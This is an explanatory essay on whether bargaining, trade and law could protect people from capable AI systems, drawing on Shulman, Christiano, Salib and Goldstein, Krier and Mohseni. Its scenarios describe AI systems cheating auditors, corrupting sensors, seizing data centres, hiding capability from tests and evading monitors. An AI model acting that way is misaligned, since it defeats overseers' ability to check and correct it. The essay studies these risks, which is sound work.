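*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025 that mostly supports Shulman's view, raises the second possibility, that people will not want honest advice. The notes respond to the idea that people could lose their influence to AI step by step even if no AI system tries to seize power. They include a guess that, if alignment is solved, all of humanity losing power is ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power in a few people. Only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and they could get truthful advice and deal with each other repeatedly.

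But the notes also include an attempt at the best case for the other side. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies are spread over several rival blocs, and their AI systems do not seek power but are not fully aligned either. Most people come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down the long-term danger. Truthful systems are still on sale, but when their users warn other people, those people treat the warnings as attacks. The scenario does not refute Shulman, because its AI systems are imperfectly aligned, but it does show that an honest adviser is useful only to someone who wants to hear from it.

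David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who helped develop the idea of gradual disempowerment, defends the third possibility. He argues that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, the representatives would not necessarily solve important collective problems in people's favour. Shulman conceded something similar about the largest powers, writing that the United States and China "might well wreck the world" by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, although he thought they probably would not. Advisers that warn each government about the danger of a race still cannot make the other government's promises credible.

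Shulman nevertheless thought that reasonably effective alignment would remove most of the risk, and that company boards could hardly cause extinction unless alignment failed in an extreme way. His argument addresses the risk of extinction better than the risk of replacement. Leaders and major shareholders who follow good advice may keep their power and wealth while everyone else loses their wages. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that if human labour loses its value, most income will go to the small fraction of people who own capital.

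### How hard it is to check

One participant suggested that Critch and Christiano were picturing different kinds of check-in. If a single team can correct a system in a couple of days, it makes sense to call the system only slightly misaligned at the start. If the check-in takes a large fraction of the human effort that went into training it, the system was badly misaligned all along. The participant guessed that Christiano expects check-ins to become much harder as systems grow more capable. Critch may expect them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a company trying to keep up with its competitors.

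Much of the disagreement may be about whether checks on AI systems will stay easy. If they do, an agreement between companies to keep them could protect people for as long as it lasts, and only the agreement is missing. If checks keep getting harder, the same agreement only gives alignment researchers more time. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano noted that people who deploy an AI system now often have to understand it quite well, but that AI is likely to take over this work too. Fewer and fewer people could then tell whether a check was meaningful.

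### A society that watches carefully and still fails

Christiano described such a world in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he posted in 2021 soon after Critch's essay. AI systems run factories, invest money and design weapons. People can no longer judge the systems' designs or plans, so they judge the results by checking that investments grow, customers like the products and cities survive simulated wars.

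Early on, people catch the systems cheating. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. In a war game, defensive drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages from the city are reassuring. People fix each problem by checking more. They penalise systems for frauds discovered later, audit the auditors and watch the city by satellite. When criminals use drones to steal and kidnap, new rules make it easier to trace each attack to someone who can be held responsible. Countries sign treaties that seem to work, since nobody is dying.

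Vigilance works for a while because people can still recognise a failure. But machines gradually build and run the sensors, audits and treaties too. AI watchdogs can always produce a frightening story, and people cannot tell which stories are true. People could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. In the end, machines corrupt the sensors and seize the data centres, and the reports continue to show no problems even though people are dead or powerless.

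Christiano says every machine in this story is misaligned, because each looks for plans that people will later judge to be good, even if they aren't. An aligned watchdog would explain how the sensors would fail and suggest policies to prevent it. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on bargaining alone, because a treaty can appear to work while protecting no one if the systems that verify it aim only to avoid reports of a breach.

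But the story doesn't show that bargaining is useless either. The United States does not stop partly because it fears falling behind China, and Christiano lists deals made in advance among the things that could have prevented the disaster.

In Christiano's story, which he did not offer as a forecast, alignment is harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expects, each at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile. It centres on a world where only about three years pass between life becoming somewhat strange and AI progress running far beyond human understanding. He thought this was a bit fast and that a slower change would be much less frightening because people would have more time to solve the problems.

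### What would change their minds

Shulman said his argument would be weaker if AI let tiny companies or countries match the great powers in AI or in weapons of mass destruction before those powers could stop them, because a deal among a few governments would then no longer be enough. Christiano did not name a test, but his questions to Critch suggest that to change his mind, he would have to see AI systems that told their owners honestly where things were heading, and owners who understood and still lost control because their competitors would not stop. Kosoy would presumably have to see aligned systems fail to work out how to cooperate when their users asked them to.

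Critch's test was whether the largest technology companies would stop trying to make their systems do what the companies want. In 2026 the large AI companies still train their systems to follow instructions and check them for misbehaviour, and they have sometimes delayed a model because of the results. By that test, Critch has no reason to stop steering new researchers towards bargaining.

The test may be too easy to pass, though. Christiano objected that the companies in the Production Web are also trying to control their systems, and failing. He thought early work on alignment could make a large difference because few people were doing it and a research field is hard to expand quickly once the need becomes urgent. He also expected many customers to be satisfied with systems that only appeared to do a good job, so commercial pressure might not make the systems safe. Knowing whether the companies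 are succeeding would therefore be more informative.

Events in 2026 support Christiano's worry more than Critch's optimism about company-funded alignment. Companies have reported systems that deceived people or went well beyond what they were asked to do. These were failures to control particular systems, and some happened in tests, so they are weak evidence about whether well-aligned systems would still push people out through competition. The gradual failure Critch describes would be harder to see, because a board's decision to have one fewer check-in isn't an incident that a company would report.

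## The view that trade, law and cheaper negotiation will protect people

Critch and Christiano both want AI systems to care about what people want, but they disagree about whether that would be enough. Other writers think people could live well alongside AI systems with quite different aims, as long as both sides traded and obeyed the same law. These AI systems would own property and bargain with people for themselves. A related hope is that AI systems bargaining on people's behalf might make negotiation so easy that people could settle conflicts they now leave to markets or regulators.

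### Sharing a law instead of values

The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, describes asking his students what sort of robots they would like in the future. Most wanted weak ones that would be stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Hanson thinks this is a mistake. Someone who had to move abroad, he argues, would look for a country where they could earn a living, buy good things cheaply and keep what they owned, rather than one full of stupid and sickly people or one chosen from a survey of national values.

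Hanson compares people in a world of far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, but they can live on their savings if the locals respect property. He thinks people could also live comfortably on their savings in an economy run by machines, because it would be so rich. He thinks this is especially likely if the machines keep the peace among themselves under the same law that protects people's property. Living on savings would not be possible for people who had none when their jobs disappeared, unless somebody gave them a share.

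One of Hanson's readers asked why anyone who could make robots value obeying the law would not give them other good values too. One answer is that a robot could obey the law without valuing it, if it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. The researcher Matthew Barnett makes a similar prediction in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of short posts. He expects AI systems whose aims differ from people's to ask for legal rights, get jobs and trade their work for property, because this will serve them better than trying to overthrow governments. *Consider granting AIs freedom* adds that some might instead try to escape to computers outside their developer's control, and that people would probably see either behaviour as dangerous.

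The same reasoning might hold even for an AI system that had no use for people. An attempted takeover can fail or be discovered too early, and fighting destroys things. A system that could already get rich lawfully would have little reason to take the risk. But this reasoning applies only to deliberate attacks. People have wiped out many species without any hostility toward them, by clearing the forests they lived in. An AI system that wanted more land and energy could do the same to people unless their property rights were respected.

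### How contracts could make peace pay

The most detailed version of this hope is *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them or their property. They have in mind systems of very roughly human ability whose goals conflict with people's. Under current law, a company owns its AI system and can delete or retrain it at any time. The company has good reason to do so if the system pursues its own goals, which gives the system good reason to resist.

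They represent this as a game. The first number in each cell is the AI system's payoff and the second is people's. For people, attacking means shutting the system down, retraining it or taking complete control of it.

| | People attack | People leave the AI system alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI system attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI system leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

People and the AI system each do better by attacking, no matter what the other does. The two companies that both drop human review are in the same position. Both sides therefore attack, and each ends up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threatening to punish the AI system adds little deterrence, because it already expects people to shut it down.

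Salib and Goldstein first consider giving an AI system a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. People could still make the system work for them, but would have to treat it somewhat better. Suppose the system then gets 1,500 by obeying and people get 3,500. The system prefers this to a fight, which would give it 1,000, and people prefer it to leaving the system alone, which would give them 3,000. But the result depends on the total of 5,000, which is the value of a surprise attack. If that value were only 3,999, no division could give the system more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. The system would also suspect that people would take the right away again, because honouring it costs them money.

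A peace treaty would not work either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to punish the winner. But courts can enforce ordinary sales. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and sue if the buyer didn't provide it. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by a surprise attack.

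Property would also give the AI system something to lose, so fines and bans could influence it. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AI systems to buy weapons or to improve their own abilities without human oversight, and requiring them to report how they use their computing power. They would not let AI systems copy themselves freely or keep their workings private. Privacy would make it harder for people to judge a system's strength, the problem of private information that Fearon described.

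Supporters of this view also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Religious conflict is less common today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. These studies are about groups that could go on benefiting from each other, and the main doubt is whether AI systems and people would be in that position.

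### What a winner could do with the winnings

The model overstates how safe peace is. Salib and Goldstein assume that a trade next year is worth as much as a trade today, and write that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth even 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, less than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. A 0.1% chance before each trade that the whole arrangement breaks down would have the same effect, even if the AI system were patient.

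The model also lets the gains from trade grow forever while the value of winning stays at 5,000. In reality, a winner could use what it captured to produce more. Suppose an AI system and people each control half of the world's resources. The AI system produces 100 units a year from its half, and trade with people adds 3. A war would destroy a fifth of all resources, and the winner would get the rest. If the AI system won, it would have 80% of the original resources instead of 50%, and could produce 160 units a year. If it lost, it would produce nothing. Fighting would give it more on average if its chance of winning was above 103/160, or about 64%. Without any trade the threshold would be 62.5%, so trade makes very little difference. If trade added 50 units a year instead of 3, the threshold would be about 94%.

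In this example, then, it is mainly the danger of losing that deters the AI system from attacking, unless trade with people is a large part of what it earns. Salib and Goldstein argue that this danger would last for a long time. To ignore it, an AI system would need cheap weapons that left factories and power stations intact and worked before people could respond. Even people who were about to lose could destroy things the system wanted. Salib and Goldstein mention that people could set this up in advance, so that a successful takeover would automatically trigger the destruction.

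Salib and Goldstein set aside AI systems powerful enough to overcome these protections. If the first systems that people consider giving rights to are that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." A less powerful system might also use its rights to trade peacefully, save its earnings and attack once it was strong enough. Salib and Goldstein admit that this could be worse than an early conflict, which people would have had some chance of winning. They hope the bans on self-improvement and weapons would prevent it, but those bans depend on people detecting violations by systems that are becoming richer and more capable. Goldstein has argued elsewhere that commitment problems are especially likely between people and AI systems, and contracts for vaccines would not remove this one.

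### What people would still have to sell

Trade also requires people to have something that AI systems want. The usual argument that people will comes from the theory of comparative advantage, which economists developed to explain trade between countries. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) applies the theory to a future in which AI is better than people at everything.

In his example, a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value if an AI system uses it to see a patient for an hour, while a human doctor produces only $200. But the same computing power would produce $2,000 if the AI system used it for electrical engineering. If the doctor sees the patient and the AI system does the engineering, they produce $2,200 together. If the AI system sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can earn in another job, which is less than $200.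 So it makes sense to hire the doctor, even though the AI system is five times as productive at her job.

More abundant computing power would not by itself defeat the argument, because as long as the supply is limited, somebody has to choose how to use it, and a richer society will have more valuable uses for it. Salib and Goldstein make the same point about an AI system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It might pay people to look after its computers so that it could use its own computing power to find primes.

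The argument fails if AI systems and people need the same scarce thing. Doctors need energy, both directly and in their food, even though they don't use computer chips. Suppose the energy that keeps the doctor alive and working for an hour could instead run an AI system that produced $1,000 of value. The AI system's owner could pay up to $1,000 for that energy, while the doctor could pay at most $200. Smith compares this to what happened to horses. They could still pull things after cars arrived, but people had better uses for the land and labour that horses required.

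Smith doubts that energy will be the main constraint. The cost of building a chip factory has doubled about every four years, while energy prices have changed little, so chips may stay scarce for reasons other than energy. Salib and Goldstein add that a powerful AI system might make energy less scarce by helping to build fusion reactors. But when Smith reposted his essay in 2026, he emphasised that people might need laws to limit the land and energy that data centres can use. Companies that own data centres would have a strong interest in opposing such laws. People would have to defeat that opposition politically, because by then they might not be able to outbid the companies for land and energy.

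The theory of comparative advantage predicts little about the quality of any jobs people keep. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that people could be left with only a few tasks, at a fraction of today's wages. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that if AI systems can do everything people do and cost less to keep running, it would make more sense to use the resources that keep people alive to run more AI systems. Smith thinks most governments would step in before people starved. That seems likely while governments still depend on their citizens, but people would then be relying on politics rather than trade to survive.

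### Trade without a court

Some of this work also covers the case where no court could force a powerful AI system to do anything. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even in their best case, with plenty of trade ahead, mutual attack is a stable outcome. A side that expects the other to attack does better by attacking too, because its payoff is 1,000 instead of 0. Each side will choose peace only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

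How confident an AI system must be that people will choose peace depends on how much peace is worth to it. Suppose each side chooses once, at the start, between attacking and trading permanently. If a lifetime of trade is worth 10,000 to the AI system, it should choose trade as long as it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that people will do the same. If trade is worth only 5,001, it has to be 99.9% sure. Salib and Goldstein think law could help even here, because granting AI systems the rights would signal that people understood the gains from trade and meant to pursue them. This would reassure an AI system that preferred peace, but it would not restrain one that expected to win easily.

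In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi proposes giving AI systems the right to refuse work, earn wages and own things such as shares and land. His proposal is similar to Salib and Goldstein's, but he says they imagine AI systems that still want to employ people, for example to maintain data centres. Anyone who doesn't assume this needs another reason why AI systems would respect the property of people they would not hire.

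Hanson's idea of a single law suggests that AI systems might hesitate to take people's property, because they might worry that other AI systems would take theirs next. A historical case that Salib and Goldstein cite partly supports this idea. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants could not recover money they had lent to the prisoners, and became reluctant to do business with Portugal. The seizures frightened other property owners, as Hanson's idea predicts, but the Inquisition carried them out anyway. AI systems might also find it easy to reassure each other that a rule applied only to humans.

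### A data centre and its neighbours

The second hope starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that when one party's activity harms another, the two could often settle the matter without a regulator if bargaining were cheap and easy.

Suppose the fans of a new data centre keep ten households awake. For each household the noise is as bad as losing $300 a month, or $3,000 for all ten. The data centre could install quieter fans for $2,000 a month. If the households have a legal right to quiet, the data centre will install the fans, because it would otherwise have to pay the households at least $3,000 a month to put up with the noise. If the data centre has a right to make noise, the households can offer it $2,500 a month, or $250 each, to install them. This leaves the data centre $500 a month better off and the households $500 better off in total, which is the Nash solution if the households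 bargain as a group. The fans become quieter in both cases, but the legal right determines who pays because it sets the disagreement point.

Suppose that finding everyone, negotiating, and checking that the fans are quieter would cost $1,500 a month. The deal would create only $1,000 of benefit, so nobody would pursue it, and the noise would continue if the data centre had the right to make it. If AI agents could do this work for $10 a month, the deal would be worth making.

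Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, wrote *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* in a personal capacity. He imagines everyone having an AI agent that knows their preferences well and constantly negotiates for them. If a family's child has asthma, their agent could ask the agents of delivery trucks for a fee to use the family's street, and each truck's agent would decide whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbour were in labour and needed to get to hospital, the agents could clear the road for her at no charge. Ten thousand residents could form a group almost instantly to bargain with a factory that wanted to pollute more.

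Obadia (2026), in a plan for a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, similarly hopes that AI agents will negotiate and verify agreements as people's "faithful representatives". Experiments can partly test whether they can do this. *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, for example, describes one in which language models barter with each other.

Even when negotiation is cheap, one person can block a deal by holding out for more money. A developer who needs the consent of every homeowner on a street may face one who demands a fortune. Krier suggests that the homeowners privately tell a program the least they would accept, and that the program then makes the developer a single offer at the same price for everyone. He thinks nobody would then gain by exaggerating. But if everyone has to agree and everyone gets the same price, the highest demand sets the price. Suppose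 nine homeowners would accept $100 and the tenth would accept $200. If the tenth asks for $300 and the developer can afford it, all ten get $300 instead of $200, so the tenth gains by exaggerating. Krier also suggests taxing people on the value they claim, which deals with this more directly, because someone who says their house is worth $10 million would have to pay tax on that amount.

### When people have little to offer

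Coase's argument works only if people have secure rights or something to offer. Suppose the ten households lose their jobs to AI and can now pay at most $100 a month each. If the data centre has the right to make noise, together they can offer it only $1,000 a month, half the cost of the quieter fans, so the noise continues even if negotiation is free. The households are in a much better position if they have the right to quiet, but they may sell it. If each is desperate enough to accept $150 a month, the data centre can buy the right from all ten for $1,500 a month, which is less than the fans cost.

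Krier recognises this problem. He gives the example of a poor farmer who sells a factory the right to pollute because he needs the cash. In his view, deciding who starts with which rights is a constitutional choice. He would begin with existing law and let democratic governments change it. For some decisions, such as what a neighbourhood should look like, he would give each person an equal vote regardless of wealth. He also suggests that governments provide basic agents to people who can't afford them, or give everyone an allowance of computing power to use as they like.

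A better agent would not help the ten households much, because it would still have only $1,000 to offer. An allowance they could sell or trade would help more, but they would then depend on a government to keep providing it. Krier also relies on governments to enforce the agents' contracts and ban things that no payment could make acceptable, such as creating a pandemic. He concedes that nobody can force a government to keep its promises, but argues that public records of deals and automated audits would make abuses easier to see. Citizens would still need some way to stop those abuses.

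People would also need agents that were on their side. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of AI agents, notes that companies will design these agents and profit from them. An online shop's agent, for instance, might not look very hard for a better price elsewhere. Krier expects people to abandon disloyal agents because switching would be easy. That should work when customers can see that a price is bad, but it is less reassuring if Christiano is right that customers are often satisfied with systems that only appear to do a good job.

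Even loyal agents could leave people worse off in the long run. In the fourth version of Critch's Production Web, people lose their leverage through deals they mostly like. Courts would have enforced most of those deals. To protect people, the law would have had to stop them from selling some things even when they wanted to, and someone would have had to identify those things while people could still refuse.

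## The view that no bargain lasts once humans have lost their leverage

Trade, law and easy negotiation protect people only while they have something to offer or withhold. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), the philosopher Aydin Mohseni argues that people will lose this leverage as AI systems become more capable, and that their welfare will then depend on whether the systems care about them. Mohseni uses "mutualism", a biological term for a relationship that benefits both species, to mean the hope that people and AI systems will get on well whatever the systems care about. He counts Smith's argument about comparative advantage and Hanson's about law as versions of this hope.

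### Better than no deal, worse than before

Research on bargaining between people and AI systems has mostly focused on whether the two would fight. Mohseni asks whether a peaceful deal would leave people better off than they were before AI. It might not, because bargaining guarantees each party only its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal, and the arrival of AI can lower that point for people.

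Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes of grain a year. An automated company settles upstream and can outbid the village for water. If it did, the harvest would fall to 40 tonnes. The company offers to leave enough water for 60 tonnes if the villagers maintain its pumps, and they accept. The company has used no force and both sides prefer the deal to no deal, but the village harvests 40 tonnes less than it did before the company came.

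In Mohseni's model, people and the population of AI systems divide a fixed stock of resources. Most of his results treat all the AI systems as a single party. Six quantities describe the two sides' positions:

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability | How much of its own goal the AI system achieves with each unit of resources |
| Independence | The fraction of its productivity that it would keep without people, from 0 to 1 |
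| Alignment | The weight it puts on people's welfare rather than on its own goal, from 0 to 1 |
| Bargaining power | Its advantage in dividing the gains from a deal, for example because it is patient or acts fast |
| People's cost of conflict | The fraction of their pre-AI welfare that people lose if bargaining fails |
| The AI system's cost of conflict | What it loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce |

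Alignment here means something narrower than doing what a principal wants. It describes how a system acts, and Mohseni makes no claim about whether the system feels anything.

People's welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share of the resources and s is the productivity of the resources they hold. Each additional unit of resources helps them less than the one before. Before AI, people held all the resources (x = 1) with a productivity of 1 (s = 1), which gives a welfare of about 0.632. If AI makes the resources people hold ten times as productive, they need only a tenth of all resources to be as well off as before, because sx is still 10 × 0.1 = 1.

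### When trade is enough

Suppose an AI system that doesn't care about people at all would produce 100 units of whatever it wants if people helped it and it kept all the resources. If its independence is 0.8, it would produce 80 units without people. If it gives people a share x of the resources in return for their help, it produces 100(1 − x), so it will give them at most 0.2. People need 0.1, so a deal can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other. At an independence of 0.95, the system would give at most 0.05, half of what people need.

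Sustaining people's work also takes some minimum share of the resources, since workers have to eat and their roads and schools need upkeep. In general, independence must be below 1 minus the larger of two shares: the share that makes people as well off as before and the share that sustains their work. If these are 0.1 and 0.05, independence must be below 0.9.

This condition doesn't depend on how capable the AI system is. A system ten times as capable would produce 1,000 units with people's help and 800 without it, so it would still give up at most a fifth of the resources. Competition between AI systems for human help can raise people's share to 1 minus independence but no higher, because no company would bid more than the help is worth. Comparative advantage shows only that people add something to what AI systems produce, while Mohseni's condition requires them to add more than it takes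 to keep them as well off as before.

Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. An AI system with nearly all the bargaining power gives them only enough to keep them working, or enough to match their disagreement point if that is higher. Suppose people would lose half of their pre-AI welfare in a conflict, leaving them with 0.316. The 0.05 share needed to keep them working gives them more, 0.393, so they end up with about 62% of their pre-AI welfare. This holds even if the system could produce nothing without them.

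In one of Mohseni's illustrations, capability, independence and bargaining power all rise together. A good agreement remains possible until independence reaches about 0.67, but people stop getting one at about 0.34 because the system bargains so strongly by then. He also tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values. A mutually beneficial agreement was possible in 62% of them, and the two sides reached one without any alignment in 37%. These figures depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

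The ability to do damage can also protect people. If an AI system is fully independent, people can keep a share of 0.1 only if the system would lose more than a tenth of its potential output when negotiations fail. Being able to destroy 20 units of output is enough when the system produces 100 units, but not when it produces 1,000. Mohseni doesn't call this mutualism, because the system would be better off if people did not exist.

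Very unequal partners sometimes stay together in nature. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside the cells of animals and plants, have lost most of their genes to their hosts and survive because the hosts need them. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do one of their essential jobs. Domestic animals have lasted partly because people control their breeding. An AI system might keep people on similar terms, but those who hope for mutualism have a different kind of relationship in mind.

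Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AI systems become more independent as they become more capable, and that the damage people can do shrinks relative to what AI systems produce. If new tasks for humans kept appearing, trade could protect people indefinitely.

### How much an AI system would have to care

Once an AI system is fully independent and people cannot hurt it, its only reason to leave them anything is concern for them. If a system of capability 10 leaves people the 0.1 share they need, it gives up 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit of its own goal, and people get a welfare of 0.632. By its own standards, the system gains from this only if 0.632 times its alignment is greater than 1 minus its alignment, which requires an alignment above 0.61. At capability 1,000, leaving the same share means giving up 100 units, so the system has to weigh people's welfare about 158 times as heavily as its own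 goal.

| AI capability | Productivity of resources in human hands | Share people need | Alignment must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.994 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.61 |

The last row shows the hopeful case, in which resources in human hands become more productive as fast as AI becomes more capable. Supporting people then takes fewer resources, and the lower bound stays where it was. Mohseni doubts this could continue for long, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far.

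These figures are minimums, however the two sides bargain. If the AI system has all the bargaining power, it can pick the share it likes best, and the thresholds in the first and third rows rise to 0.73 and 0.996. The rise towards 1 occurs whatever units are used to measure welfare and the AI system's goal, but a single figure such as 0.61 means little because it depends on those units.

Mohseni adds two complications. A system may have learned to care about something that only partly tracks people's welfare, such as their ratings of its work. If the rating changes by half as much as welfare does, a system with a nominal alignment of 0.9 bargains like one with 0.82. People may also want to keep the power to correct AI systems. This makes a system less able to achieve its own goal, so it needs some alignment to accept correction, and more if correction is more likely.

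### Whether AI goals are insatiable

The rise towards 1 depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as a system becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes worth ever more to it relative to its worth to people. About 42% of the combinations needed an alignment of at least 0.9 when he ran the model with such goals, and none did when he used goals whose value did not grow with capability.

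The premise rests partly on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals may all seek money, computing power and influence because these help with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful but objects that this does not show how much of it an AI system would seek, or how much harm it would do to others to get it. He could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that showing AI systems would permanently disempower humanity requires showing that they lack such concerns almost completely. Showing that they are misaligned is not enough, since a system that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned without being dangerous.

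As evidence, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognise a bad plan, but its answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do while pursuing a goal of its own. In Mohseni's terms, a system with the scruples Thorstad describes is one with high alignment. Thorstad's objection is therefore mostly a reason to expect alignment to go well, and gives little reason to think people could do without it.

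Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but says the idea may not predict much, because without knowing an agent's goals, one often cannot tell which of two options gives it more power. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which are the systems that most concern Mohseni.

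*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that a single open-ended goal among many would be enough to make an AI system want more resources. A person's need for oxygen is easy to satisfy, but their wish to improve the world is not, so their preferences as a whole are never satisfied. Even an AI system that only wanted to paint one car red could use more resources to make sure the car stayed red.

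The claim that a system's appetite for resources never quite reaches zero is weaker than the one Mohseni needs. Suppose a system already has nearly everything it wants, and one more unit of resources is worth 0.001 to it and 1 to people. If it had no concern for people, it would take the unit, but an alignment of just over 0.001 would be enough for it to leave the unit to them. Mohseni's conclusion requires the system's appetite to keep growing relative to people's needs, which is less obvious.

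Developers might also be able to choose how AI systems weigh risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes training systems to value each additional dollar less than the last. Such a system would rather have $40 for certain than a half chance of $100. In one example, a misaligned system thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and that there is a 51% chance people will pay it as promised if it cooperates. A payment worth $394 in total, or about 10 cents a day, would be enough for it to cooperate.

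Forethought acknowledges that this would not work on a system almost certain to win. Such a system would risk little by rebelling, so its dislike of risk would not deter it. The proposal therefore depends on people having enough leverage to make rebellion risky, although systems with limited wants would also need less alignment later.

An AI system might also get everything it wants without taking what people have. Mohseni accepts that people would then lose nothing if bargaining failed, but he replies that a system with insatiable goals would want their resources as well.

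### The dangerous years before independence

If people can see a bad bargain coming, they may prefer to stop AI development while they still can. Mohseni treats this as a commitment problem with two periods. People can freeze the first period's arrangement for good, or let AI advance and bargain again from a weaker position. In a worked example, he varied the later system's independence and bargaining power. With an alignment of 0, people stopped in 65% of cases even though some later division would have been better for both sides.

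More alignment can make this waste more common. At an alignment of 0.8, people stopped unnecessarily in 86% of cases, because a fairly well-aligned system already gives them an excellent deal in the first period and they don't want to risk losing it. The figure falls to 43% at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998.

The waste would also disappear if an AI system could bind itself in advance to a later division. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page on the If Anyone Builds It website, advises against relying on this. An AI system that people could still shut down might promise them a large part of the future, but it probably would not value keeping promises for its own sake. Mohseni is slightly more hopeful about a device that enforces the promise, though the device would have to bind an AI system that might later outwit its enforcers. The two sides would also have to bargain over the device's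 terms, so people would do better to settle them early.

Goldstein also argues that war between people and AI systems is unusually likely if the systems have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's. An AI system's strength is hard to judge, and he expects power to shift quickly and sometimes in jumps. More data and computing power make AI systems steadily better, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems can help to build their successors. The prospect of such a shift has led to attacks before. In 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. An AI system that expected people to attack for the same reason might attack first.

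Goldstein also thinks that such a war would be hard to limit. Human armies often respect obvious limits, such as a coast, a border or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, because each side expects the other to respect them too. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore the better choice for a side only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. An AI system may have no civilians or cities for people to spare in return for the AI sparing theirs, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

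Goldstein argues about what makes war likelier, but he does not estimate the risk. He limits his argument to AI systems in a middle range of power. If they were vastly stronger than people, he writes, a model of strategic conflict would apply no better than it does to people stepping on ant-hills. War is therefore mainly a danger during the transition to the situation Mohseni describes, in which people could lose most of what they have without any fighting.

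People need to know how capable an AI system is to decide when to stop it. Mohseni shows how a rule of halting capable systems can defeat its own purpose. Suppose that letting a weak system continue is worth 10 to people, a capable aligned system is worth 20, and a capable misaligned one is worth −100. If half of the capable systems are misaligned, a capable system is worth −40 on average, so people halt any system they know to be capable. If one system in five is capable and tests reveal every system's true ability, people continue only with the weak ones and get 8 on average.

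But a capable system can pretend to be weak. If tests catch half of the pretenders and a system gains much more from continuing than it loses by pretending, then every capable system pretends. People still do best by continuing with the systems that look weak, but they now get only 4 on average. Aligned systems pretend too, so catching a pretender doesn't tell people whether it is misaligned. This last conclusion depends on Mohseni's version of alignment, in which an aligned system cares about people's welfare but has no objection to deceiving them. Developers who also managed to train systems to be honest would get more accurate test results.

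### Copies and chokepoints

In practice there are many AI systems, and people copy some and retire others. Mohseni considers variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose an aligned variant leaves people 10% of its resources and a misaligned one leaves them nothing, but monitors take half of the misaligned variant's resources whenever they detect it. If they detect it 15% of the time, it loses 7.5% on average, less than the 10% the aligned variant gives away, so the misaligned variant spreads. If they detect it 30% of the time, it loses 15% on average and dies out.

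The result is more fragile if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because fewer honest monitors remain as misaligned variants spread. If detection starts at 30%, misaligned variants take over once they make up more than a third of the population, compared with about 78% if detection starts at 90%.

AI systems' concern for people also weakens when several systems share it, because each would prefer that another use its resources to support people, and the systems that do so grow more slowly than the rest. In Mohseni's model, one insufficiently aligned system with some resources of its own can eventually push people's share down to the pre-AI level or below, so having one very well aligned system is not enough.

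Whether selection works like this depends on who selects. Companies now decide which models to copy, and Mohseni counts retiring a model or switching to another supplier as penalties for misalignment. These penalties work only if developers and customers can tell which systems are misaligned, and Christiano doubted that customers could.

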